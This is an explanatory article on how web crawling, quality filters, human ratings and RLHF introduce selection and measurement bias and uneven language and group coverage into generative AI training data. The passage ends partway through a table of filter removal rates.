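# Subjective bias and uneven coverage in crowdsourced and web-scraped training data for generative AI

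## How scraped text and human ratings become a generative model

A generative model produces new text, images or other media after training on a very large number of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write text. Developers build generative models from text and images that software collects from the web, and from the judgements of people who write, label or compare answers. Some languages, places and views make up much of the web while others hardly appear, and the people who rate answers bring their own tastes and convictions. How much of this bias and uneven coverage reaches the finished tool depends on what developers do at each stage of training.

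### From the crawl to a base model

The work starts with a crawl, an automated collection of web pages. Most developers use at least part of Common Crawl, a non-profit's web archive and the largest free one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the archive is not a random sample of the web, because its software works outward from a starting list of sites. In the lecture slides *Data, Data, and Data*, Held, a researcher who worked on training data at Meta, puts the archive's size at roughly 100 trillion tokens. A token is a short chunk of text, often a common word or a piece of a longer one. The early language model BERT was trained in 2018 on about 3 billion tokens, all from English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

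Companies supplement Common Crawl with a good deal of other data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists pages from the company's own crawler, material from partners, conversations with users, text from other AI models, and work samples from experienced professionals. The total exceeds 10 trillion tokens of text and a billion images. The summary gives no share for each language, only the phrase "Multilingual, with strong English coverage" and a remark that other languages have substantial representation. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, names a few languages, including English, Chinese, Basque and Breton, but also omits their shares. Outsiders cannot tell from such documents how well any group is covered, and AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries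 assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counts about 20 models with no summary at all.

Raw web text is full of spam, duplicates and boilerplate, so developers filter it. A quality filter is a rule or a classifier (a small program that sorts documents into classes) that selects which documents to keep. Filters can remove as much as 90% of the raw text, according to Ziems and colleagues. Someone has to define what a good document is, and that definition can reflect human taste. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI kept web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit users' preferences shaped the model before anyone rated its answers. After filtering, developers also choose how often to draw on each source, which Held calls curation.

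The next stage is pretraining, in which the model receives text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, which start out random, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict scraped text. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) describes this stage as estimating a distribution, meaning that a model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. That goal does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, or decent ones from vile ones. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that base models reproduce the patterns of their data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity.

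### From a base model to an assistant

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may well add five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. People write some of these examples from scratch, as they did for Dolly-15k, a dataset from the software company Databricks, but often other models generate them. Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, so the tendencies of that model, and of the people who trained it, passed into Alpaca.

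People can compare two answers faster than they can write an excellent one, so the next stage uses comparisons, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. (A rater is anyone who labels, scores or compares texts or images for training.) The records of these choices are called preference data. A small group of people can supply a great many of them. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for its PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

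A model produces too many answers during training for human raters to judge them all, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the preference data. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that raters would have chosen. Training then uses this score in place of the raters' judgments.

In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its earlier version, because training for high scores alone can erode much of its language ability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained with RLHF, to those of much larger base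 models. According to the same book, companies keep collecting preferences and updating the reward model in production, rather than going through the stages only once.

Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Some developers replace human raters with an AI judge, which is cheap and fast but can pass on its own biases. Both methods still depend on human judgement. With an AI judge, the few people who write its instructions make the important choices that many raters would otherwise make.

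Image generators learn from scraped pairs of images and captions. The caption is often alt text, the description that a website attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. The model learns to produce pictures that fit a given description, so its output depends on what people photograph and post online and on how they describe it. If photos of Indian weddings are captioned "Indian wedding" while photos of other weddings are captioned only "wedding", the model may learn to leave Indian weddings out when the prompt is just "wedding".

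### Bias as a gap from a target population

*TED-On* (2019), a framework for studying behaviour on online platforms, uses terms from survey research. It defines error as any difference between the value a study obtained and the true value, and bias as the systematic part of that error. The true value depends on whom the data should represent, so researchers must specify a target population before they can measure bias. From here on, bias in training data means a gap between the data and the stated target population, which is the people, languages or situations that a tool is meant to serve. A collection that is 90% English may suit a homework helper for students in Ohio, but the same collection is badly biased for students on the island of Java.

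Choosing which population the data should represent is partly a moral decision. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of an image search for "CEO". Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results with 5% women would match the population of actual chief executives, but they could also teach children that the job belongs to men. If the target is instead the people who might one day hold the job, the same results are far off. Statistical methods can measure the distance to either target, but they can't determine which target is right.

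Selection bias arises when some texts or people are more likely than others to be included in the data. It includes under-coverage, where part of the target population cannot be included, and over-coverage, where the data include material from outside that population. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) applies both terms to human feedback for AI. Surveys have long had this problem. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting unrepresentative samples, gives the example of a magazine that wrongly predicted an election because it drew its sample from a list that did not represent the voters. People can also decline to take part, and a growing number of websites ask crawlers not to collect their text, which keeps it out of collections that honour the request.

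Measurement bias can arise even when the right people are in the sample, if the question, scale or interface records something other than what the designers meant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the word "helpful" as an example. When asked which answer is more helpful, one rater picks the more informative, another the more comforting, and a third the one with steps to follow. The dataset records all three judgements under one label. Each rater may be consistent, so asking the same question twice would not expose the problem.

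The distinction matters because the remedies differ, as Suresh and Guttag show with a hypothetical example of two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more photos of women. Her colleague has a system that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it seldom recommends women. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes. The smile detector had too few women in its data, whereas the hiring system learned from prejudiced ratings, and adding more of the same ratings only repeats the prejudice. In the paper's notation, collecting more data changes the function *s*, which draws the sample from the population, but not the function *t*, which turns the quality of interest into a recorded label.

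Subjective bias is a systematic lean in labels or ratings that comes from who judged (selection) and how they were asked (measurement). Human ratings can have both problems at once. Ordinary carelessness scatters ratings in all directions, so its effects tend to average out as ratings accumulate, but a systematic lean remains.

### Uneven value, quality and fairness

Training data varies in value in two ways that need separate treatment. First, useful information is concentrated in some sources and nearly absent from others. BERT's developers used Wikipedia without filtering it because they assumed it was good. Held writes that most of a random sample of Common Crawl is "garbage (or worse)".

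The other sense concerns moral and cultural values, since some people's values appear in the data far more often than others'. OpenAssistant Conversations, a public project that the German non-profit LAION started in 2022, gathered example conversations and ratings from over 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages. Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. The dataset therefore holds plenty of evidence about what young men interested in AI consider a good answer, but very little about what older women would prefer.

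Adding another encyclopaedia to the training data supplies more facts but may not improve the balance of values, and may even worsen it if the same sort of people wrote the encyclopaedia as wrote the existing data. A few good accounts of a fact, in usable form, may be enough for a model to learn it, but a contested moral view's share of the data matters in itself because a base model learns frequencies.

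The effects on outputs also fall under two headings. One is quality, meaning how often a tool makes errors, especially where its data are thin. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photos widely used in research, came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom, for instance, in pictures from India or Pakistan than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Quality can be poor even when bias is zero. Suresh and Guttag note that if a group makes up 5% of the population, a perfectly proportional sample can still hold too few examples of it for a model to learn well.

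Fairness concerns differences between groups, either of users or of people depicted in the outputs. A tool that answers less well in some dialects treats its users unequally, which Ziems and colleagues call a quality-of-service harm. Anthropic acknowledges a difference of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 5: "Output quality varies by language." A tool that stereotypes a group or leaves it out causes a representational harm, which the user may not notice. For example, someone in Toronto who asks for a picture of a street in Lagos may be pleased with a caricature without recognizing it as one.

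### How a skew can grow

A finished model can be more lopsided than its data, even though ideal training of the base model reproduces the data's split. Suppose 80% of the scraped texts on some question say A and 20% say B. Training penalizes the base model for giving low probability to what the texts contain. If the model assigns probability *p* to A, its average penalty (the cross-entropy) is −0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*). This is smallest at *p* = 0.8, which matches the share of texts that say A.

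But the model still has to pick an answer, and most systems have a setting for this, the temperature *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.2 becomes 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.68, gives about 0.94 and 0.06. Many systems can also take the most likely answer every time.

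| How the system picks | Says A | Says B | Users out of 1,000 who see B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 20% | 200 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 59 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 0 |

(The arithmetic treats A and B as single tokens. In longer answers the temperature acts on every token, and the exact figures will differ.)

If the people the tool serves are split evenly between A and B, the crawl shifts the balance from 50 to 80 percent, and the sampling rule shifts it further, to about 94 percent. The process can repeat when a model trains on another model's output. OpenAI discloses that GPT-6 Astra learned partly from text written by earlier OpenAI models. In the extreme case, where a second model learned only from the first one's outputs at temperature 0.5 and was sampled at the same setting, odds that began at 4 to 1 and rose to 16 to 1 would reach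 256 to 1.

RLHF also concentrates the output, but which answers become more common depends on the raters. *Express Your Doubts* observes that a model earns the highest possible reward by always giving the single top-scoring answer. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this. If raters prefer A, the majority answer becomes even more common, but if they prefer B, the minority answer can overtake it. Human ratings may therefore increase, reduce or reverse a skew from the web, and experiments are needed to determine which happens.

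The next sections follow the order in which a model is built. They start with the contents of the crawl, the filters, and the particular problems of small languages, then cover the raters, their task, how their answers are combined, and the resulting reward model. The last sections cover tests of the finished model, methods for filling gaps in the data, and open questions.

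## Measuring what a web crawl contains and leaves out

Common Crawl publishes a new archive about once a month. According to its announcement, the November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Nobody can say what fraction of the web that is. Allison (2025) asked the project's mailing list in *CC as % of the web?*, and Henry Thompson, a researcher who studies the archive, answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". He explained that servers now generate most pages on request, using details such as the visitor's country and cookies, so the number of possible pages has no limit. A crawl can therefore only be a sample, and its biases depend on how the crawler picks pages.

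### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed the project's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023. The crawler keeps a database of known addresses, 25 billion of them at the time, and visits a small part of it each month. Since 2017 it has ranked sites mainly by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from all the others. If *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from site *y* to site *x*, then the score of *x* is

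*H*(*x*) = Σ 1/*d*(*y*, *x*), summed over all other sites *y*.

In harmonic centrality, a site that links directly to *x* adds 1 to *x*'s score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to *x* adds nothing. A parish newsletter with direct links from three sites and ten more sites two links away scores 3 + (10 × 1/2) = 8. Harmonic centrality treats all linking sites alike, whereas Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important sites. The engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality keeps out spam better than other measures.

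Every page on a domain gets the domain's score. The software then raises the priority of addresses it has never visited, or has not visited for some time, and works down the list until it has filled the month's quota. The crawler is more likely to visit a high-scoring domain and takes more of its pages. It still takes only a selection, so each archive has some Wikipedia articles but never the whole encyclopaedia. The director defended the quota, then about three billion pages, by arguing that a crawl ten times larger would reach further down the ranking and bring in "more junk".

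The crawler's rules and location also affect which pages it collects. It avoids overloading any one server, so highly ranked domains tend to have fewer pages than their rank would suggest, according to the project's notes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, so a page missing from this month's archive may well be in an older one. It saves almost nothing except HTML, so it misses most reports that exist only as PDFs. It runs on computers in the United States, and many multilingual websites show American visitors the English version by default. It also obeys robots.txt, a file on each website that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Facebook has blocked it for years, and the *New York Times* now does too.

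These rules affect which languages and opinions the crawl contains, even though none of them is about either. If few other sites link to a community's websites, the crawler will collect few of their pages, even if many people read them.

### The sites it keeps reaching

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), by three of the project's engineers, estimates how much of the sample stays the same from one crawl to the next. It models the domains the crawler can reach as balls in an urn. Each crawl draws a share *c* of the balls, and between crawls a share *α* survives while new balls replace the rest. If all domains behaved alike, the fraction of one crawl's domains that reappear *k* crawls later would be *cα*ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

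Crawls from 2020 to 2025 did not fit this model. The overlap between pairs of crawls implied different values of *c* and *α* than the growth in the total number of distinct domains did. The two sets of values agreed much better once the model included a permanent core, the share *κ* of domains that every crawl reaches. The overlap then becomes *κ* + (1 − *κ*)*cα*ᵏ and never falls below *κ*. The estimate of *κ* was about 0.4 from both kinds of data.

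That is 40% of the domains the crawler could reach, not 40% of the web, and real domains are never quite permanent. A stable set of domains can also keep supplying new pages. Common Crawl (2026) reports that 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages in its June 2026 crawl came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The core still matters a good deal to a developer who combines many monthly archives to get more text, because its domains can contribute to every archive, while a site outside it may contribute once or not at all.

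*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), also from Common Crawl, found that sites the crawler covers more fully do not tend to have better text. For each of 5.65 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) in a crawl from early 2024, Ostendorff compared the share of known pages that the crawler had fetched with the share of fetched pages that passed a quality filter from IBM. The rank correlation was −0.08, where 1 would mean that better-covered hosts always had better text and 0 would mean no relation. Across six crawls between 2021 and 2024, it ranged from −0.06 to −0.15.

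Ostendorff estimates that the 2024 crawl left 58 million high-quality pages unfetched although the crawler already had their addresses. Many were at regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, and "good" means only that a classifier predicted the text would be useful for training. Scores differ widely between classifiers. One classifier in the study, DCLM, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, while another scored English hosts higher. A crawler that prioritized high-scoring pages would build one classifier's bias into the sample before any filtering began. Ranking by links can also narrow coverage. In a simulation with room for 10% of the pages, ranking by harmonic centrality, a link-based measure, reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .de or .org), compared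 with 422 for a random order.

### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio measures such gaps by dividing a group's share of the data by its share of the target population. A ratio of 1 means proportional coverage, 2 means twice the proportional share, and 0.5 means half.

Suppose the target population is everyone in the world, about 8.3 billion people, grouped by first language. The page shares below are for August 2026. The English figure comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and counts pages with at least 500 characters of text and no other detected language. The other two come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that quotes Common Crawl's official table. That table covers all HTML pages, so the English share has a slightly different base. All speaker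 numbers are approximate.

| First language | Native speakers | Share of world population | Share of pages | Coverage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 390 million | 4.7% | 35.9% | 7.6 |
| Gujarati | 65.5 million | 0.79% | 0.0127% | 0.016 |
| Amharic | 35 million | 0.42% | 0.0046% | 0.011 |

English has about 475 times as many pages per native speaker as Gujarati. Amharic accounts for only about 100,000 pages in a crawl of 2.14 billion.

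The ratio depends on the target population. If that population includes everyone who speaks English, including some 1.1 billion second-language speakers, the ratio for English drops to 2.0. Also counting the 25.0% of pages that mix English with another language raises it to 3.4. For a tool meant only for Ethiopia, where roughly a quarter of the people grow up with Amharic, the ratio for Amharic is about 0.0002.

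The ratio also depends on the program that labels the pages. Common Crawl uses a detector that recognises 160 languages, and counts each page under the first language the detector lists. The world has several thousand languages, so most of them have no row in the table.

Regional ratios can also be calculated, because many web addresses end in a country code. In the 2026 crawls, Common Crawl places 29.70% of pages in Europe, 8.89% in Asia and 0.61% in Africa. Europe has about 9% of the world's people, Asia 59% and Africa 19%, so the ratios of page share to population share are 3.3, 0.15 and 0.03. These ratios are lower bounds, because the 44.95% of pages ending in .com or .net are not assigned to any continent. North America gets only 1.59%, mostly because American sites rarely use the .us ending. The true gap between Europe and Africa could be smaller or larger, depending on who owns the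 .com sites. Africa's share has doubled from 0.30% in 2017, but the share of .com and .net shrank over the same period, so some of the growth may be a change in which endings people choose.

### Who turns the crawlers away

Some gaps exist because website owners block crawlers. More and more sites disallowed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, after the company announced in August 2023 that it would obey robots.txt. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied which sites did so, using the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites according to Chrome usage data. They downloaded the files in September 2025 and reconstructed earlier years from copies in Common Crawl. GPTBot was entirely disallowed by 10.6% of the sites, and by 25.2% of the thousand most popular. Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, was disallowed by 9.5%, and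 Google's search crawler by only 4.0%.

News sites block AI crawlers far more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates for political lean and factual reporting. Of these outlets, 34.2% blocked GPTBot, and the rate varied widely by rating.

| MBFC rating of the outlet | Share that blocks GPTBot |
| --- | --- |
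| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

When outlets block crawlers, they introduce selection bias. Suppose a collection has equal amounts of text from outlets with high and low factual ratings. Removing the outlets that block crawlers leaves 44.6% of the high-rated outlets and 96.3% of the low-rated ones. If blocking is unrelated to an outlet's size, the low-rated outlets then supply more than twice as much text as the high-rated ones.

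MBFC's ratings are subjective, since its reviewers decide what counts as neutral and which reporting is factual. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore tried a second measure that does not depend on reviewers. Earlier researchers had matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and scored websites by who shared them. Among 15,200 such sites, 18.5% of those with a politically balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mostly by Republicans. Sites in the centre are still the most likely to block it, but the large difference between left and right disappears. This may be partly because the second list includes many sites that are not news outlets. I would still trust the finding about the centre more than the one about left and right.

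*[...]*

The outlets' refusals coincide with a change in the training data. FineWeb is a cleaned English dataset that the company Hugging Face makes from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets with high factual ratings from MBFC fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. By MBFC's ratings, hyperpartisan content also grew, from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. These hyperpartisan figures are presumably shares of the text from rated outlets, not of all FineWeb, but the paper does not specify the base. By the audience measure, the hyperpartisan share rose less, from 27.7% to 31.0%.

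Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not say that blocking caused the shift. Three of the five years passed before the wave of refusals began, so there could be other causes. Partisan sites may have published more, for example. The timing of the refusals is clearer. In September 2022, sites with balanced audiences and sites with one-sided audiences refused CCBot at similar rates, 2.6% and 3.0%.

More reassuringly, the same paper found that newer crawls had not declined in educational quality. The share of FineWeb text that a classifier scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. It rose even though more than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for educational value, came from domains that now block CCBot from those same pages. Common Crawl as a whole also resembled the visited web in topics and languages, except that it had less adult content and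 more German. That resemblance is weak evidence of how well the crawl represents the world's population, however, because half of the most visited sites are in English and few people in China use Chrome.

Text from a publisher that blocks some crawlers can still reach a model. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but refuse others, so two companies that scrape the web can end up with different newspapers in their training data.

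### Pages that language models wrote

A crawl also picks up text from earlier language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. Before 2022 the share was close to zero. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives.

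Programs that detect AI text miss some AI pages and flag some human ones, so the share of pages they flag can differ from the share that AI wrote. Let *p* be the true share, *s* the fraction of AI pages that a detector catches, and *e* the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. The flagged share is then *f* = *sp* + *e*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*f* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*). If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 70% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human pages, the true share is 0.15/0.65, or about 23%.

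It is difficult to estimate *s* and *e* for real web pages. To estimate *e*, Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on crawls from before 2022, when hardly any page could have contained AI text, and treated every flag as a false alarm. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. To estimate *s*, they used collections of texts whose origin is known. They then used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the AI share together, so that uncertainty about the detectors widens the final intervals. They also used post-stratification to match the sample to the makeup of the full crawl.

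The corrected share is 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The interval for the second figure, 15.4% to 18.4%, understates its uncertainty. The main detector caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in tests, which used models from around 2023. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that the tests did not include. If the detector does worse in those languages, the true share is higher. The count also covers only text from language models, not the output of older translation programs, which is a particular problem in small languages.

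The share of pages containing AI text also varies with a site's position in the network of links. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank. In the most central tier, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central, which includes sites for dog walkers, roofing contractors and local clubs, the share was 27.5%. The two outermost tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021. Government and university sites have changed least, at about 6%, compared with 29.5% for .com sites.

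A crawl might find knowledge and opinions on small local sites that the big sites lack, but a page that a model has written or polished may reflect the model's tendencies instead. A developer who collects more small sites to broaden the data will also collect more AI text. How much of it reaches a new model depends on later filtering, since the 24% refers to pages in the crawl, not to the text that developers finally use.

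### What outsiders can learn about a closed model

FineWeb includes the URL and collection date of every text, so anyone can repeat these measurements on it. The training data for most leading commercial models are closed. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, but Baack notes that the company gave no such information for GPT-4, citing competition, and that Meta similarly stopped giving such information with Llama 2.

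Common Crawl's public index shows which pages of a website are in each archive, and old copies of the site's robots.txt show which crawlers it refused and when. Common Crawl also publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received. These records can show whether a text was available to a developer that relies on Common Crawl, but not whether the developer kept it. Nor does refusing a crawler guarantee that a site's text stays out of the training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may block GPTBot yet admit ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions. If OpenAI trains on its chat logs, the site's text can enter the training data through them.

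The European Union's AI Act requires the public summaries described in the previous section, and the European Commission published a template for them in July 2025. For scraped data, a company using the template names its crawlers, gives the period of collection, and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them, with a shorter list for small companies. It also names the large public datasets it used and describes the languages in its data. It reports the total amount of text as one of three broad bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which is why OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is no more precise.

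An outsider can use a list of domains to check whether the data includes the news outlets that block crawlers or any large Amharic site. The list does not have to include amounts, so a domain that supplied a billion tokens can look the same as one that supplied a small fraction of that. The other 90% of domains are not named, and small local sites are the most likely to be among them. Companies also do not have to disclose how their quality filters work or how often they repeat each source in training. The template does not require them to state any group's share of the data, which is needed to calculate a coverage ratio.

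## Choosing quality filters and checking whose writing they remove

A quality filter can discard most of what a crawl collects, so it can change a group's share of the training data as much as the crawl does. When researchers run writing by or about different groups through common filters, the filters usually remove it at different rates, and which group loses the most text depends on the filter. This happens even though developers don't set out to remove writing by or about groups such as rural teenagers or Black Americans.

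### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a blocklist. Google researchers built C4, a widely used English dataset, from the Common Crawl archive of April 2019. They removed every document containing any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The list includes "sex", so the filter can remove a long guide to contraception for using that word once. Developers also block entire sites. The makers of the Falcon models used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

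Hand-written rules filter pages by their form. For C4, the developers deleted lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, then dropped documents with fewer than five sentences. Such rules take little compute to run and anyone can read them, but their thresholds suit ordinary prose. A rule against pages with too few letters, meant to catch garbled text, also removes pages full of formulas. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, applied a standard set of rules to 39.1 billion English pages and kept 32.6% of them. They kept 87.3% after dropping five rules, loosening three, and exempting pages on mathematics, science and code from all the rules.

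Other filters measure how closely a page resembles some reference text, often Wikipedia. One method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and computes the page's perplexity. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of the page's *N* words, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A page whose words typically get a probability of 1/200 has a perplexity of 200. A lower perplexity means the page reads more like Wikipedia, and the developer discards pages that score above a cutoff.

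A developer can also train a classifier on examples of good and ordinary text. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as good examples, and random Common Crawl pages as the contrast. The classifier counts words and short phrases, multiplies each count *x*ᵢ by a learned weight *w*ᵢ, and adds the results to a constant *b*. It then converts the total, *z* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, into a score between 0 and 1:

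score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Words common in the good examples raise a page's score, and words common in the rest of the web lower it. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores instead of using a fixed cutoff, so a low-scoring page still had some chance of being included.

Toxicity classifiers use the same technique, but they learn from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Subjective bias can therefore enter the data at this stage, before anyone rates a chatbot's answers.

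The most recent kind of filter is based on a language model's quality scores. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5. Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have taken too much computing, so the developers trained a small classifier to predict its scores. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that applying this classifier took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips and kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

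A filter's name is a poor guide to which pages it will keep. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) compared a perplexity filter and a classifier that both use Wikipedia as the standard. They ranked 50 topics by each filter's average score, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.38.

### The school newspaper study

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, were the first to test a filter of this kind on writing whose social background they could trace. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description because OpenAI had not released it. They trained their version on 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, and on 240 million words from Common Crawl. On held-out text, it told Common Crawl apart from the other three sources 91.7% of the time.

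They then needed a single type of writing from many kinds of places. American high schools often publish student newspapers online, and many use the same website template, which made the articles easy to collect. After cleaning, the dataset had 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, written between 2010 and 2019. The researchers matched each school to census data for its ZIP code and county.

Topic strongly affected the score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, after adjustment for length and pronouns. Sport added 25 points. Each doubling of an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. A student's three paragraphs about her grandmother's cooking therefore start at a disadvantage even if they are well written.

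The researchers also averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression on 968 schools, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Schools scored higher if they were larger, in urban counties, or in places with more graduates or more expensive homes. Each link is modest, and a doubling of home values, for example, is associated with one extra point.

The differences add up, though. Suppose one school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $400,000. Another has 500 students and is in a fully rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. The study's coefficients predict a gap of 12.5 points between them, with 6.9 from location, 2.4 from education, 2.0 from home values and 1.2 from size.

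These factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so plenty of rural papers score well. The school regression also leaves out topic. Students in wealthy suburbs may write more about national politics, and part of the link with wealth would then come from their topics rather than how they write. The dataset does not show which student wrote an article, so it has no information on individual family income. It is also not a random sample, since it includes only schools that chose one website template.

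Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three human standards of quality and found little evidence that higher-scoring texts are better. Scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, the filter's scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. One question asked whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and essays answering it scored 67 points higher than those on the baseline question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

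Exam marks and literary prizes are also biased, according to the paper. But the filter scored an essay 67 points higher because the exam question was about advertising, which is hard to justify under any definition of quality. The filter mainly measures resemblance to its reference texts, and people in some places write more like those texts than people elsewhere.

### Other people whom filters remove

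Lucy and colleagues extended the approach from schools to 10.3 million websites. Many sites have an "about" page where the owner states their job, location and interests. The researchers paired each about page with another page from the same site and ran ten quality and language filters on the second page. For most filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages.

With a filter like GPT-3's, that cutoff removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. A developer building an assistant for homeowners would lose much of the relevant expertise. With a Wikipedia classifier, the same cutoff removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". Pages by sopranos and composers scored very high under that classifier, and about a third of them remained when the researchers kept only the top 10% of all pages.

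Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average. Some expected biases did not appear, however. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, and individuals' pages survived more often than organizations' pages, many of which were lists of products. In a regression that included topic, region and type of owner, topic usually had the largest effect on quality scores. Several filters removed more pages from Asia, partly because of errors in language identification.

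Blocklists and toxicity classifiers affect different people from those whom similarity filters affect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five samples of Common Crawl, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions seven filters removed. Four of the filters show the pattern:

| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
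| --- | --- | --- |
| The bad-word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| A toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
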